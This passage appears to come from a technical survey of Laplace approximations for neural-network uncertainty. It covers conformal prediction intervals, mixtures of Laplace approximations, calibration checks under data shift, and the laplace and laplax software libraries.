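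The growing standard deviation limits overconfidence in classification, but in regression, adding it to the prediction can make the problem worse. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend bounding the inputs and choosing the first points at random within those bounds, which reduces but does not remove the problem. They also suggest using other activation functions or keeping the search close to the existing data.

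### Guaranteed coverage with conformal prediction

Kim and colleagues use conformal prediction to scale their intervals by a high quantile of the ratios between held-out errors and predicted standard deviations. To get 90% coverage from 1,000 held-out examples, they take the 901st smallest ratio. If a new example comes from the same source, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 positions when ranked with the others. The chance that it is no larger than the 901st is therefore at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%.

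The guarantee holds even if the Laplace approximation is poor, but the intervals may then be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a sparsely sampled region. Intervals of constant width covered 89.9% of targets overall but only 84.0% in the sparse region.

Setting the interval width from the network's predicted noise level raised coverage in the sparse region to 90.2%. With last-layer Laplace uncertainty added, coverage was 89.9%. The Laplace term slightly improved the *interval score*, which penalises wide intervals and missed targets, from 2.68 to 2.64. The predicted noise level had already made intervals in the sparse region about 4.4 times as wide as those in a well-sampled region with the same true noise. It probably included some of the network's own error there, so it did not measure aleatoric uncertainty alone.

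The gains on eight real data sets were also small. Compared with the predicted noise alone, the Laplace term made the intervals 1.3% narrower and improved the interval score by 1.1%, while coverage stayed close to 90%. For the 20% of test points farthest from the training data, the interval width hardly changed and the score improved by 1.8%.

If new data come from a different source, the guarantee fails, and the Laplace term may not widen the intervals enough to compensate.

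*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports better results when calibrating small models with a method that combines conformal prediction and distillation than with Laplace. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

Like the Laplace approximation, variational inference and SWAG cover only one minimum of the loss. This did little harm in the benchmark by Daxberger and colleagues. They cite the possible explanation that even the region around one minimum can contain quite different functions, because the network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way.

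Eschenhagen, Daxberger, Hennig and Kristiadi proposed a way to cover several minima in 2021. Train K networks from different random starts, fit a Laplace approximation to each, and combine them:

p(θ | D) ≈ π₁ N(θ₁*, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(θ_K*, Σ_K),

where the weights πₖ add up to 1. A classifier averages the class probabilities from the K approximations using these weights. In regression, the variance of the combined prediction is the average of the K variances plus the variance of the K means.

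Suppose three equally weighted networks predict 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1, each with a Laplace variance of 0.10. Their combined prediction is 2.5. The disagreement between the networks adds a variance of 0.21 to the Laplace variance, for a total of 0.31. A plain ensemble would include only the 0.21, and a single Laplace approximation only the 0.10.

Ensembling and the Laplace approximation help in different situations. Separately trained networks can make the same prediction on an unfamiliar input because they all learned the same misleading feature, but the Laplace variance may still be large there. A single Laplace approximation can leave out a solution that another training run would find. If every network's confidence has a limit below 1 far from the data, their average confidence does too.

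In principle the weights πₖ should depend on each network's evidence, but estimates of the evidence are often too rough for this, so Thodberg used equal weights in 1993.

Gillis and Trappenberg report indirect support for mixtures. Combining SWAG Gaussians from several separately trained networks recovered much of the gap between SWAG and ensembles. That gain may come mostly from having several networks, so it does not show that a mixture of Gaussians beats a plain ensemble of the same size. A mixture also requires training K networks, which removes Laplace's main practical advantage. Adding last-layer Laplace to an existing ensemble takes little extra work. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* does this to compute confidence intervals, adding the variation between ensemble members to the Laplace variance of each.

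### What calibration on familiar data leaves untested

Calibration is usually scored on test data that resemble the training data, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that these scores are a weak guide to how a method behaves after the data change. Temperature scaling can score very well on such tests, although it applies the same correction to every input. If the test set contains no unfamiliar inputs, the scores don't measure whether a method's error bars grow correctly on them.

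Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig found in 2020 that choosing the prior precision by validation likelihood alone tended to leave the Laplace approximation overconfident on outliers. They added a term to the tuning objective that rewards spread-out class probabilities on a separate set of outlier images.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to two equally large groups of patients and is right 95% of the time for one and 65% for the other. Its ECE is zero, but anyone relying on its confidence for the second group would overestimate its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Checking the groups separately reveals the problem, but this requires knowing which groups to check and having enough labelled examples from each.

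### The software libraries

Two libraries cover most of the variants. Daxberger and colleagues released *laplace* for PyTorch in 2021. It wraps a trained network and by default uses the last-layer version described above. It relies on other packages to compute curvature, which limited the choice of approximations, so the 2021 version did not offer eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, for example.

In 2025, Weber and colleagues released *laplax*, a library for researchers who want to replace parts of the method. It is built for JAX, a Python system for numerical computing and automatic differentiation, and represents the curvature matrix by its products with vectors. At release it offered full, diagonal and low-rank approximations but no built-in K-FAC, although users could supply their own. It also includes FSP-Laplace, which lets users specify the prior on functions.

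Users of either library have to make the same four choices as in the 2021 benchmark:

1. Which weights are uncertain. The last layer is the easiest starting point for a network that is already trained.
2. How to approximate the curvature. A full matrix is practical for a small last layer and K-FAC for larger ones.
3. How to set the prior precision and, in regression, the noise level. Maximising the evidence avoids computing predictions for every candidate value, but tuning on validation data often predicts better.
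4. How to predict. If several layers are uncertain, the linearised prediction is usually the safer option. Classifiers also need either a formula or sampled scores to produce class probabilities.

How the hyperparameters are tuned can matter more than which weights the approximation covers. In the sine-wave test, Weber and colleagues also tried a last-layer approximation. It had an NLL of 1.28 when they tuned only the prior precision. Tuning the noise level as well lowered this to 0.45, slightly better than the 0.51 for an approximation over all the weights.
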